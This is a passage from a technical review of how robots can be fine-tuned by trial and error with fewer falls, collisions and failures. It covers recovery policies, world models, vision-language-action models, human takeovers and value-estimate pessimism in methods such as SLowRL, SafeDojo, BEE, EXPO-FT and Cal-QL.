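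At every step, a filter checks whether the robot's forwards or sideways tilt is about to pass a safe limit. If it is, the filter overrides the learning policy, and a recovery policy brings the robot back to a stable stand. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and pushes. The same recovery policy works for several tasks because its only goal is to stand. People set the tilt limits by hand. According to Daneshmand and colleagues, learning the limits purely in simulation often doesn't work because the learned limits don't match real contact.

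They tested the method on trotting and jumping with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during fine-tuning. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Method | Failures, trot | Failures, jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no safeguards | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with filter and recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

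These counts probably come from a second simulator, MuJoCo, though Daneshmand and colleagues don't state where they counted. They tested the policy both in MuJoCo, which handles contact differently from the training simulator, and on the physical Go2. The hardware results cover only the jump, include no run without safeguards and give no fall counts, so they can't be the source of the whole table.

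The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For jumping with safeguards, Daneshmand and colleagues give 17.5 failures in their table and 27 in their text. They say SLowRL had no failures in any run, but the table shows an average of 2 for the jump. They deliberately started with a fragile policy, which probably widened the differences between methods, because fewer bad updates would have made a sturdier policy fail.

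The methods rank the same with either figure for the jump, and both safeguards seem to help. Adding the filter and recovery policy to full fine-tuning cut failures by 47% in the trot and by 75% in the jump, or 61% if the text's figure of 27 is right. Replacing full fine-tuning with the small correction then removed most or all of the remaining failures. But the table has no entry for the small correction without the recovery policy, so it doesn't show whether the correction is safe by itself.

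On the physical robot, SLowRL raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7 in an hour, while full fine-tuning with safeguards levelled off near −15. Daneshmand and colleagues also report a 46.5% reduction in training time, which is the average of 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump, both measured in transfers between simulators.

The value estimate had to adapt along with the policy. When the researchers froze it, it kept scoring situations by the first simulator's physics, and the robot never developed a good gait. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. Its solution includes reusing stored experience and delaying changes to the policy, so that the value estimate has time to adapt.

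### Counting falls on a physical robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an older study that also paired a learning policy with a recovery policy, reports fall counts from hardware. It used the 12.7 kg A1 robot. The recovery policy took over when the body tilted more than 15 degrees, moved or rolled sideways too fast, or went outside a height range of 20 to 30 centimetres.

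In simulation, the recovery policy returned control only when a simplified model of the robot's physics predicted that the learner would stay safe for the next few steps. Without this check, the two policies can keep swapping control, which slows learning. The physical robot had too little computing time for the check, so the recovery policy ran for one second each time.

| Task | Starting point | Practice time | Falls |
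|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | From scratch | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Walking with the feet close together | From scratch | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | Simulated policy | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 |

The only falls came during two-legged balancing, the task that began with a policy trained in simulation. They are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining, because balancing was also by far the hardest task. The recovery policy controlled 82.5% of steps at first and still controlled 67.5% at the end, whereas its share for the energy-saving gait fell from 20% to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues started with a simulation-trained policy for balancing because learning it from scratch would have taken too much practice. Fine-tuning helped the robot make up to four jumps on two legs, compared with two before.

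The other two learners instead had help from a conventional controller, which calculated the motor torques while the learners chose step timing and foot positions. Yang and colleagues left the comparison methods out of the hardware experiments because those methods couldn't complete ten attempts without a fall. The recovery policy and the controller therefore account for more of the safety record than the learner's starting weights do.

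The gap between simulation and reality also affects safeguards. Yang and colleagues tried two recovery policies on the robot, a neural network trained in simulation and a conventional controller tuned in simulation. The conventional controller worked better, possibly because it had fewer parameters to get wrong. Recovery RL, a rival method, uses a danger estimate learned in simulation to decide when to intervene. In the first round of learning to walk with the feet close together, it intervened in 75.6% of steps, compared with 6.8% for Yang and colleagues' rule. The robot did not fall with either method, but it had little opportunity to learn with Recovery RL.

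### Humanoids

Humanoids have less margin for such errors, since they stand on a small area and have farther to fall. To test fine-tuning on the T1, Huang and colleagues trained a weaker policy by removing most of the penalties for wasting energy. The policy worked in MuJoCo, where it had trained, and in a second simulator, Brax, but failed on the physical robot.

Success in a second simulator is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on hardware. SLowRL's failure counts are also weak evidence about failures on hardware if they come from MuJoCo.

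During fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues removed random exploration from the physical T1, which always took the action at the centre of its policy's range. The policy explored instead inside a world model that combined the known terms of the equation of motion with a neural network's estimate of contact forces and losses. After the robot walked for up to eight seconds, the researchers updated the world model with the new data, and the policy practised inside it.

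After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly. Human operators stopped any attempt that looked unsafe and switched the motors to a mode that resists movement. The researchers measured posture, speed and reward, but did not report how often the robot fell.

Hu and colleagues made falls less harmful by hanging the humanoid from a robot arm on elastic ropes. Their robot, ToddlerBot, is 56 centimetres tall, weighs 3.4 kg and walked on a treadmill. The arm followed it sideways and forwards, detected failures and lifted it back into position. Directly fine-tuning the walking policy from simulation went well at first, but then the policy's reward collapsed. The ropes limited the physical damage but didn't prevent the collapse in reward.

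A more restricted kind of fine-tuning avoided the collapse. Hu and colleagues had trained the policy on 1,000 simulated robots with different physics, giving it a short list of numbers that described each robot's physics. Nobody knows the right list for the physical robot, so they first found one list that worked reasonably well across all the simulated robots. On hardware, they adjusted only that list and a new value estimate, and kept the rest of the policy frozen. After 20 minutes, the robot walked twice as fast as it had before fine-tuning. Like SLowRL's small correction, this restriction leaves the robot few ways to lose what it learned in simulation.

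The amount of support from the arm also mattered. When the arm held the robot high throughout training, the robot learned quickly but did badly once the arm came down, because it had learned to rely on the ropes. When the arm stayed low, the robot fell often at the start and collected poor data. Lowering the arm gradually, by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps, worked best. A full-size humanoid would need an industrial arm or a crane to support it in the same way.

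None of these experiments compares how often the same robot falls when it learns the same task from random weights and from a policy trained in simulation. Huang and colleagues come closest. They removed the pretraining of both the policy and the world model, and the humanoid then mostly learned to stand still. But they ran this test in simulation and reported reward and speed instead of falls. A robot that stands still rarely falls, so a fair test would count falls until both learners walked equally well. It would also record how hard they fell, since the pretrained robot would be moving faster from the start.

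### Practising inside a learned world model

Engineers have to build a physics simulator by hand, including every object in the scene. A learned world model can replace the simulator by predicting what the robot's cameras would see. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model to improve vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a model pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot demonstrations. In its tasks, a robot arm has to move objects without touching an obstacle.

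The world model is a video generator that takes the current image and eight planned small movements, produces the next eight images, then continues from its own output. One neural network uses the generated images to assess whether the task is succeeding, and a second estimates the chance that each movement will hit the obstacle. For each starting scene, the policy tries 16 sequences in the world model. Training then favours those that score well on the task and have a low predicted collision risk, with the usual adjustable penalty to keep the average predicted risk within the safety limit.

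Every collision the system learned from was simulated, so practising in the world model added no accidents on hardware. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 simulated attempts, half of them with collisions. They used only 50 demonstrations per task from the physical robot, all without collisions.

The next table shows results in the simulated test environment, averaged over 16 tasks.

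| Method | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52% | 36% |
| World model, reward only (WMPO) | 61% | 36% |
| Safety budget, no world model (SafeVLA) | 54% | 29% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 27% |
| Filter that corrects unsafe actions (AEGIS) | 32% | 19% |

Practising for reward alone in a world model improved the robot's task performance but did not reduce collisions. The separate safety cost did reduce them, and it worked almost equally well without a world model. With the obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo collided in 26% of episodes, compared with 24% for SafeVLA.

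On physical robot arms, SafeDojo completed 70% of attempts without touching the obstacle, compared with 10% for the starting policy and 36% for the best alternative. These figures come from ten attempts at each of five tasks. Another method, which practised in a world model without a safety cost, completed 66% of its attempts but only 22% without contact, so it hit the obstacle in about two thirds of its successes.

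When the world model misses a collision, training can reward the movement that causes it. Errors also build up because each generated clip starts from the previous one. SafeDojo reports a predicted collision cost of 0.10 against a budget of 0.20, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the robot will stay within a safety budget in use. Its collision labels are only yes or no, so a light brush counts the same as a blow that breaks the gripper.

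Levy and colleagues recorded such an error on a physical robot, a Go2. They built a world model from simulated data, and the robot planned by using it to predict the outcomes of many possible action sequences and favouring the most promising. They had the robot cross sloping panels covered in Teflon, with slippery plastic wrapped around its feet. The model had learned from simulated ground with more grip, so it predicted firm footing. When the foot slipped, the robot's plans didn't allow for it.

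To correct the model, the researchers collected real data with the robot and retrained only the part that predicts the results of actions. They left the parts that interpret observations and judge progress unchanged, reasoning that a peg close to its hole indicates progress under any physics. The prediction error on the slope fell by three quarters, and the model began to predict slips. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task, the robots improved steadily on the slope, on soft foam and in two assembly tasks, while the policies that other methods fine-tuned directly barely improved or got worse. The correction still required the robot to slip in the real world, whereas SafeDojo's policy practises entirely in the world model and gets no such feedback until someone collects new data.

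The world model's usefulness depended on simulated failures. Levy and colleagues deliberately filled its training data with clumsy actions, failed attempts and recoveries. In a simulated peg-insertion test, the full system succeeded 90% of the time. When they trained the model on the same amount of data from expert behaviour alone, success fell to 10%.

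## Policies learned from demonstrations and robot foundation models

Many robot policies are first trained on recordings of people doing a task well, the same kind of expert-only data that worked so poorly for Levy and colleagues' world model. A robot trained this way begins its own trials with sensible movements, but it has learned little about mistakes or how to recover from them.

### Copying a person

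In imitation learning, a person first performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). The robot records its camera images and the person's commands, and a neural network learns to give the same command when it receives the same images. This training needs no reward and no attempts by the robot, so the only accidents during training are those the demonstrator causes.

When the network controls the robot, one mistake can lead to another, a problem roboticists call compounding error. If the gripper stops a centimetre to the left of anywhere it went in the demonstrations, the network has no example of what to do from there. Its next command is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a wrong command takes the gripper even farther from where it went in the demonstrations.

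A worst-case calculation gives an idea of how fast it can grow. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never finds its way back after the first one. Over T steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ for t from 1 to T, which is at most

εT(T + 1)/2.

At ten commands per second, a 50-second task has 500 steps. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of error at each step (ε = 0.001) and never recovers, it goes off course in 39% of attempts and spends an average of 107 steps there. If it always recovered at the next step, the average would be half a step. Real robots fall between these extremes because some small errors correct themselves. The worst-case bound grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so long tasks are affected most.

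One remedy is to let the robot run, have a person correct it in the situations it reaches, and add the corrections to the training data. This approach, called DAgger, has had mixed results on hardware. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on eight tasks. The average rose only from 20.5 to 22.1 successes in 30, and successes on a pool shot fell from 23 to 14. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to teach a robot to plug in a phone charger, and success fell from 90% to 63%. The method trains the robot to copy human corrections, which can be inconsistent, and uses no reward to measure which corrections helped.

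### How a vision-language-action model works

Most current work on imitation uses vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines them as systems that take images and a written instruction and directly produce control commands. This excludes models that only choose from ready-made skills, so GPT-4V's program for opening the door wouldn't count.

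An early example, RT-1, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a model pretrained on internet images and text, then also trained on RT-1's robot data. This became the standard design. Later models include OpenVLA, whose code is public, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence.

The pretrained part turns the camera images and the instruction into an internal description of the scene. In many models, a smaller network called the action expert turns that description into movement. It often learns by a method called flow matching. During training, a demonstrated sequence of actions a is mixed with random noise w in some proportion s, which gives

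x = (1 − s)w + sa,

and the network learns to predict a − w, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, it starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. The result is a chunk of actions, perhaps a second's worth, which the robot carries out before or while the model plans the next one. Different noise leads to different chunks. One might grasp a mug by the handle and another by the rim, but nearly all of them resemble something a demonstrator did.

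Such a model can learn what a mug looks like from internet data, but it has to learn how hard to grip one from robot data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe high-quality demonstrations as expensive and difficult to collect in large numbers.

According to the Stanford CS 224R lecture *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, imitation learning typically plateaus at around 80% success, while robots that work unsupervised often need 99% or more. Fine-tuning by trial and error is meant to remove most of the remaining failures, but the robot has to risk more failures while it learns.

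### Small corrections or a changed model

Standard reinforcement learning can update a whole vision-language-action model, but according to Stanford's CS 224R course, this takes a massive amount of practice and the results are limited to simulation. On physical robots, researchers use methods that need less data.

BEE keeps the model frozen. The model, π0.5, proposes a chunk of actions, and a small network adds a correction to it. During practice, a person can take over at any time. A separate network learns from these takeovers to predict how a person would change a given proposal, and how much such changes vary. The correction then trains to raise the value estimate while staying near the predicted human action. For the phone charger, the limit is

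(1/D) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3,

where D is the number of values in the chunk, aᵢ is one value in the robot's action, âᵢ is the value the person would probably choose, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of human choices. People corrected some joints about three times as consistently as others. If the predicted spreads match, an equal deviation counts nine times as much on the most consistent joint as on the least consistent one.

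An adjustable penalty enforces the limit, so the robot sometimes exceeds it. The limit is on how far the robot departs from what a person would do, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

EXPO-FT changes the model itself. At each decision, π0.5 produces eight action chunks and a small network makes an edited copy of each. The robot carries out whichever of the 16 has the highest value estimate. π0.5 also keeps training by imitation, on both human examples and the robot's own successes. When Dong and colleagues froze π0.5 and trained only the other parts, the robot no longer reached perfect success in the same amount of practice.

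Both designs limit exploration to a small range of plausible actions. Suppose an arm takes seven commands, each between −1 and 1, and an edit can change each by at most 0.2. Edits to one proposed action can reach at most 0.2⁷, or about one part in 78,000, of the space of possible actions. Such a robot is very unlikely to flail like OpenAI's imagined factory arm. Zhao and colleagues observed that BEE's movements were smooth from the first episodes, while those of RLT, another method that builds on a frozen model, were visibly jittery early on.

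Narrow exploration can also keep a robot from ever trying the right action. On one of BEE's tasks, hanging a bag of snacks on a rack, π0.5 never succeeded after imitation alone. DSRL, which learns only what noise to give the action expert, raised success to 13%. BEE reached 85%, because a person's corrections could show the robot actions that the frozen model would not have proposed.

### Fast learning with few trials

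The number of trials in the harm formula is much lower now than when robots learned such tasks from scratch. In the table, EXPO-FT's figures cover eight tasks and BEE's cover four, one of which is simulated.

| System | Demonstrations per task | Practice per task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC | About 100 | 200 episodes | About 30% | About 90% |
| EXPO-FT | 10 to 40 | 19 minutes on average | 68% | 100% |
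| BEE | 200 to 900 | 90 episodes (45 in simulation) | 39% | 91% |

The tasks differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. For two of BEE's tasks, success is measured only on the final, most precise phase. EXPO-FT's 100% means 30 successes in 30 tests of each task, but a robot that fails almost 10% of the time would still get a perfect score in one of every 20 sets of 30 tests, on average.

VLAC is the oldest of the three. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two images and estimate how much further along the task is in the second. The robot receives this estimate as a reward after every movement. The arm swept rubbish, moved a bowl, unfolded a mat and scooped rice. If its success rate rose linearly from 30% to 90% over 200 episodes, about 80 of those episodes were failures.

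Adding robots reduces calendar time more than it reduces exposure. The bowl task took 325 episodes per robot to reach 80% success with two robots and 64 with eight, or 650 and 512 episodes in total. Eight robots therefore finished in a fifth of the time but still made almost four fifths as many attempts.

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (2025) learns in large batches instead of updating after every few steps. According to a Stanford CS 224R lecture, its robots first collect many attempts, including human takeovers. A second model predicts how much time the task still needs, and these predictions show whether each action went better or worse than expected. The policy then trains on all the data, with each action marked as good or bad, so it can learn from failures without copying them. This doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time compared with further imitation alone. The lecture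 also cites 13 hours of operation but gives no count of failures during training.

### Showing the robot how to fail

Successful demonstrations, like recordings of skilled drone pilots, rarely show what to avoid. A recording of someone carrying a glass past a wall doesn't show the glass touching the wall, so the network can't learn from it how close is too close. VLAC's training partly compensates by reversing pairs of images, so that a hand moving away from a cup counts as negative progress. But reversing a successful recording doesn't show what a spill or a broken plate looks like.

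Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, dealt with this by deliberately recording failures that need human intervention, such as breaking a glass, spilling water, pushing an object out of reach or damaging the arm. A missed grasp usually doesn't count, because the robot can try again.

Before practice begins, the robot learns from three kinds of recording. It learns the task from successful attempts. A world model trained on both successful and failed attempts learns to predict failures, and a separate recovery policy trained on recoveries from near-failures learns to avert them. In simulation, the researchers used 20 mediocre successes, 120 scripted recoveries and between 20,000 and 200,000 sequences containing failures for each task. They produced the failures by adding random noise to the pretrained policy's actions, so these recordings resemble the accidents that exploration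 would cause.

During practice, the world model checks each action that the task policy proposes. It imagines the next H steps and adds up the predicted chances of failure, giving less weight to later ones:

C = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᴴp_H.

If C exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. In an invented example, the predicted chances over three steps are 2%, 5% and 20%, and γ is 0.9. Then C is 0.02 + 0.045 + 0.162 = 0.227, and a threshold of 0.2 would trigger a recovery even though the immediate step looks safe. The world model and the recovery policy stay frozen during practice, the latter because Li and colleagues had too little failure data to keep training it safely.

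They tested the method on FailureBench, four simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or hits an object. It led to 43.6% fewer failures on average, and up to 65.8% fewer, than the same fine-tuning method without safeguards. The next table shows how many episodes ended in failure during a million steps of practice. It also shows the results when the researchers replaced the world model's prediction with the simpler danger estimate from Recovery RL, or replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched the world model for a safe action.

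| Task | Failure | Full method | Simpler danger estimate | Planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | Puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | Ball crosses the boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | Object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | Something hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The full method did best on every task, most clearly with the rolling ball, though the differences on Obstructed Push are smaller than the variation between runs. Even with its safeguards, the robot failed about 7,100 times in four million steps, which would be unsafe if each failure caused damage such as a broken vase. A million steps is also far more than the 8,000 to 20,000 that EXPO-FT needed, so the failure totals reflect slow learning as much as poor prediction.

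On a physical Franka arm, Li and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of three tasks and reported a 73.1% reduction in failures. The failures counted are moments when the arm was in a failed state, so one long failure can count many times, and the figure doesn't measure how much less often somebody had to step in. The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches the average gain in reward from before to after practice. The unprotected method gained 15% by the same calculation, although it started lower and ended lower on two of the three tasks.

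Training the safeguard's predictor also requires failures. For the physical tasks, a person steered the arm into failures it was likely to cause, and collecting all three kinds of recording took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Li and colleagues only assumed that the objects were fragile, so the staged collisions did no damage. With real glassware, a fair count of the damage would include everything broken while training the predictor.

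They also prove that replacing risky actions improves learning if safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones. This assumption is reasonable when a collision ends the attempt, but less so when the quickest route passes close to the vase.

### When the predictor misses

Predicting failure is harder when success and failure look alike. A memory module that is almost in its slot looks much like one that is fully in. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a failure predictor modelled on Failure-Aware RL and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct (P) with the share of real cases caught (R):

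F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The predictor scored 0.33 on inserting a memory module and 0.25 on folding a towel, out of a possible 1. If its precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.25 would mean that three quarters of its alarms were false and that it missed three quarters of the real cases.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the low scores came from an image classifier, not from Li and colleagues' world model. The classifier looked at two recent frames from each of two cameras. Li's robot tracked the positions of objects, and failure in its tasks usually meant touching something or crossing a line. The low scores show that images alone can be a poor basis for prediction in delicate tasks. It is still unknown whether a world model would do better on the memory module.

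Deng and colleagues also argue that people have to help more often because the robot is stuck than because of an accident. It may, for instance, keep nudging a module against the edge of its slot without getting anywhere. Their system estimates progress after every step. If the last eight estimates show progress staying below the expected rate, the system looks up a similar situation in its memory, picks a more advanced state that the robot later reached from there, and steers the robot towards it.

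On five physical tasks, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Even the weak failure predictor cut it to 24.6%. Average success was slightly lower with the predictor than without it (77% compared with 81%), but with 20 tests per task, that difference could be due to chance.

A progress monitor doesn't replace a danger monitor, however. A robot that steadily pushes a glass towards a target near the edge of a table seems to be doing well until the glass falls. Deng and colleagues still rely on a person for rare and unsafe failures.

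### A person ready to take over

In much of this research, a person watches the robot and can take control. In BEE's experiments, the operator took over whenever the robot was about to fail in a way it couldn't recover from. The low harm during training is therefore partly a result of this supervision, since an operator who catches every serious mistake prevents serious accidents regardless of what the robot knew beforehand.

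What the prior changes is how often the operator has to act. The table gives the share of steps under human control during training.

| Learner | Task | Human control | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL or SiLRI, policy from scratch | Hanging snacks | Over 90% | 0% |
| BEE | Hanging snacks | 17% | 85% |
| HIL-SERL or SiLRI, policy from scratch | Placing a bowl (simulated) | Over 90% | 0% |
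| BEE | Placing a bowl (simulated) | 27% | 90% |
| HIL-SERL | Average of five other tasks | 34% | 81% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | Average of the same five tasks | 15% | 88% |

HIL-SERL and SiLRI, two methods for learning with human takeovers, couldn't do anything useful on BEE's tasks within the allotted episodes, so the operator drove almost all the time. Zhao and colleagues caution that the rates aren't directly comparable between methods, and 90 episodes is very few for learning a minute-long task from scratch. Still, the gap between 17% and over 90% is too large to dismiss. The prior made learning under supervision practical, and the supervisor probably prevented most of the potential damage.

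Even when a robot starts with a prior, its supervisor can still have to intervene often. In BEE, the operator controlled 12% of steps in the phone charger task but 65% in the cloth alignment task.

EXPO-FT partly tests what happens without the supervisor. When Dong and colleagues removed all human help in a follow-up test, the robot still reached 30 successes out of 30, but needed substantially more practice. It also reached 30 out of 30 when π0.5 started with random weights instead of pretrained ones, though again more slowly than the full system. So neither human help nor pretraining was essential for learning in the one or two tasks they tested. They didn't report how many collisions or drops either version caused during practice, which a safety comparison would need.

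People can also help by giving the robot better examples to learn from, rather than by stopping an accident in progress. In VLAC's experiments, they reset the robot to difficult positions or recorded extra demonstrations where it kept failing, and average final success rose from 88% to as much as 98%. Without this help, training was fragile because a run of failures could quickly ruin the policy. Zhai and colleagues describe human intervention as "more of an art than a science", and their results depended on the operators' habits.

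### Succeeding unsafely

None of these success rates measure how safely the robot acted. A robot that puts a bottle on a shelf has succeeded even if it slammed the bottle down and knocked over a salt shaker. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked for such behaviour in two existing sets of simulated tasks, one on tabletops and one in kitchens, without changing the tasks. They flagged an episode as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object not involved in the task moved more than 5 millimetres, or the robot tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. They applied each rule only where it made sense, so tilting a bottle into a wine rack was allowed.

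Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of their attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful attempts broke at least one rule. Policies that succeeded more often there weren't much safer. In one group of five, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe episodes stayed close to 50%.

Trial and error doesn't fix this if the reward is only for success. Two policies in the tabletop test were fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. They succeeded in 93% and 97% of attempts and were safe in 76% and 78%, within the range for policies trained only by imitation. Fan and colleagues point out that neither the training nor the success test penalises an unsafe route to the goal.

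The thresholds are proxies for harm, and the simulator measures brief impacts poorly. Some tasks may also make violations hard to avoid, since every successful attempt to move an object from a drawer to a counter involved one, under every policy. The ranking of policies mostly stayed the same under moderate changes to the thresholds, though. In a small trial with a physical arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

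Excessive forces also arose too quickly for an operator to prevent them by watching for hard contact. They typically lasted a single control step on the tabletops and at most 200 milliseconds in the kitchens, with little gradual build-up. An operator can stop a robot that is drifting towards the edge of a table, but preventing sudden blows requires a gentler policy or an automatic limit on force.

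None of these studies measures contact force while the same robot learns the same task with and without demonstrations. Fan and colleagues measured force only in policies that had finished training. BEE's comparison with learning from scratch counts takeovers, which depend on the operator's judgement, rather than measuring force.

Safety labels can make a policy that already succeeds safer. Fan and colleagues took a version of π0.5 that completed 99.5% of a set of tabletop tasks and collected 607 pairs of its attempts. Both attempts in each pair started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe attempt raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three runs, while its success rate fell to 98.7%.

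## Why a good starting policy can get worse during fine-tuning

Training π0.5 to prefer safe attempts barely lowered its success rate, but fine-tuning by trial and error can lower a competent policy's success rate far more. The policy's performance often drops sharply in the first trials, so the robot fails more often than it would have without further training. Sometimes performance never recovers.

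### How worse actions come to look better

Many robots learn a value estimate as well as a policy from recorded attempts before they start practising. This is called offline reinforcement learning because the robot takes no actions of its own. If the estimate for an unrecorded action is too high, the robot can't correct it by trying the action, and the policy learns to choose it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, therefore makes the estimates deliberately pessimistic. It lowers them for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the recordings.

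*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) showed how this pessimism can make a policy worse once practice begins. In a hypothetical example, a robot can pick up a mug in three ways, and each way's value is its chance of success.

| Action | True value | Estimate after pretraining | Estimate after a few trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the handle | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grasp the rim | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
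| Squeeze the body | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The estimates are all too low, but they rank the actions correctly, so the robot starts by grasping the handle. While exploring, it squeezes the body a few times. The estimate for squeezing rises to its true value of 0.30, which is higher than the handle's estimate of 0.20. The policy then shifts to squeezing, the worst of the three actions, and its chance of success falls from 80% to 30%. It recovers only after the robot has grasped the handle often enough to raise that estimate too, and the robot now grasps the handle less often.

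If the robot had happened to grasp the handle several times first, its performance would not have dropped. But real tasks involve many movements, and corrections take time to spread back from the end of an attempt to the beginning. In a simulated task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's performance recovered while its value estimates rose to a realistic scale.

Their correction puts a floor under the pessimism. CQL trains the value estimate to keep this difference small:

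average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions,

where Q(s, a) is the value estimate for action a in situation s. Cal-QL changes the first term:

average of max(Q(s, a), V(s)) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions.

V(s) is the reward that the recorded attempts earned from situation s onward. Once an estimate falls below V(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the first term, so the penalty stops pushing it down. If 40% of the recorded attempts with the mug succeeded, the handle's estimate should stay at about 0.40 or higher, so squeezing, at 0.30, can't overtake it. Grasping the rim, at 0.50, still could, because the floor protects only against actions that do worse than the recorded attempts.

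On 11 simulated tasks, the average score out of 100 rose from 44 to 90 during fine-tuning with Cal-QL, and from 42 to 71 with CQL. On a task that involved turning a pen with a five-fingered hand, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Average regret, on a scale where 1 is the worst, was 0.22 for Cal-QL and 0.41 for CQL. Regret is a better indicator of safety than the final score because it includes the bad attempts during fine-tuning, but it measures lost reward, not damage. Cal-QL's correction helped most when the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour, as expert demonstrations usually do.

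### Actions that look too good

Removing the pessimism altogether risks the opposite error. Nakamoto and colleagues split regret into two parts, which for a single attempt are

V* − V(π) = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V(π)).

V* is the best achievable value, max Q is the highest estimate, and V(π) is the value the policy actually achieves. After the mistaken switch to squeezing the mug, the two parts are 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, so the whole loss comes from underestimation. Now suppose the robot has never hooked the mug with a fast flick of the wrist, and the network estimates this action's value at 0.95 when its true value is 0.10. The two parts are then 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 and 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the loss of 0.70 comes from overestimation.

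A neural network estimates the value of every possible action, even those unlike anything in its training data. A policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to choose actions whose value is most overestimated. Trying such an action corrects the estimate, but only after the robot has made a movement that nobody demonstrated. For a physical robot, overestimation is therefore more worrying than underestimation, which at least favours actions the robot has already tried.

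Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained a policy with CQL, then fine-tuned it without CQL's pessimism. Its average score fell from 42 to 29, and its score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0. O3F, a method that explores optimistically, improved from 92 to 97 in one medium-sized maze but fell from 68 to 1 in a large one.

### Fine-tuning without the old data

In these tests, Cal-QL kept training on the old recordings alongside the new attempts. Engineers may want to discard the recordings because they take up storage, slow training or contain private material. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated kitchen. CQL and another standard method, IQL, dropped to almost no successes and never recovered. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered, but barely improved on its starting level.

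Zhou and colleagues call a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the policy can still recover. They call it "forgetting" if the damage to what the policy learned in pretraining makes recovery nearly impossible, which defeats the purpose of pretraining. They think some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in some tasks a slight change in an action turns success into failure.

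Zhou and colleagues trace the damage to a downward spiral in the value estimates. The learner adjusts its estimate for each step towards a target, which is the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next one. Early practice leads to situations that differ slightly from those in the recordings, and pessimistic training has made the estimates for these new situations very low. Suppose an attempt is going well, with a true value of 0.70, but the estimate for the next step is 0.10. With no reward yet and a discount factor of 0.99, the target is about 0.10, so the low value spreads to the current step and then to earlier ones. Old data counteracts this: when Zhou and colleagues reduced its share of each training batch from 25% to zero, the estimates fitted the new data well but drifted further and further for the old situations.

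One remedy is a warm-up phase. The robot first acts for 5,000 steps with its policy frozen to collect data from the situations it now meets. It then trains both the policy and the value estimate on the new data, without pessimism. In simulation, performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and the robot learned about as fast as with methods that kept the old data, or faster. On a physical arm that inserted pegs into holes, success rose from 13 of 20 tests to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were warm-up. A learner that had the same recordings but no pretraining scored 0 of 20 after 50 minutes. Because the policy is frozen during the warm-up, the robot still fails at its original rate for those 11 minutes.

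Keeping the old value estimate isn't always worthwhile. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an estimate learned from scratch during practice was more accurate than a reused one, which stayed too pessimistic. Zhou and colleagues found that reusing the old estimate helped in mazes, where the recordings covered many situations, but added no benefit in some other tasks.

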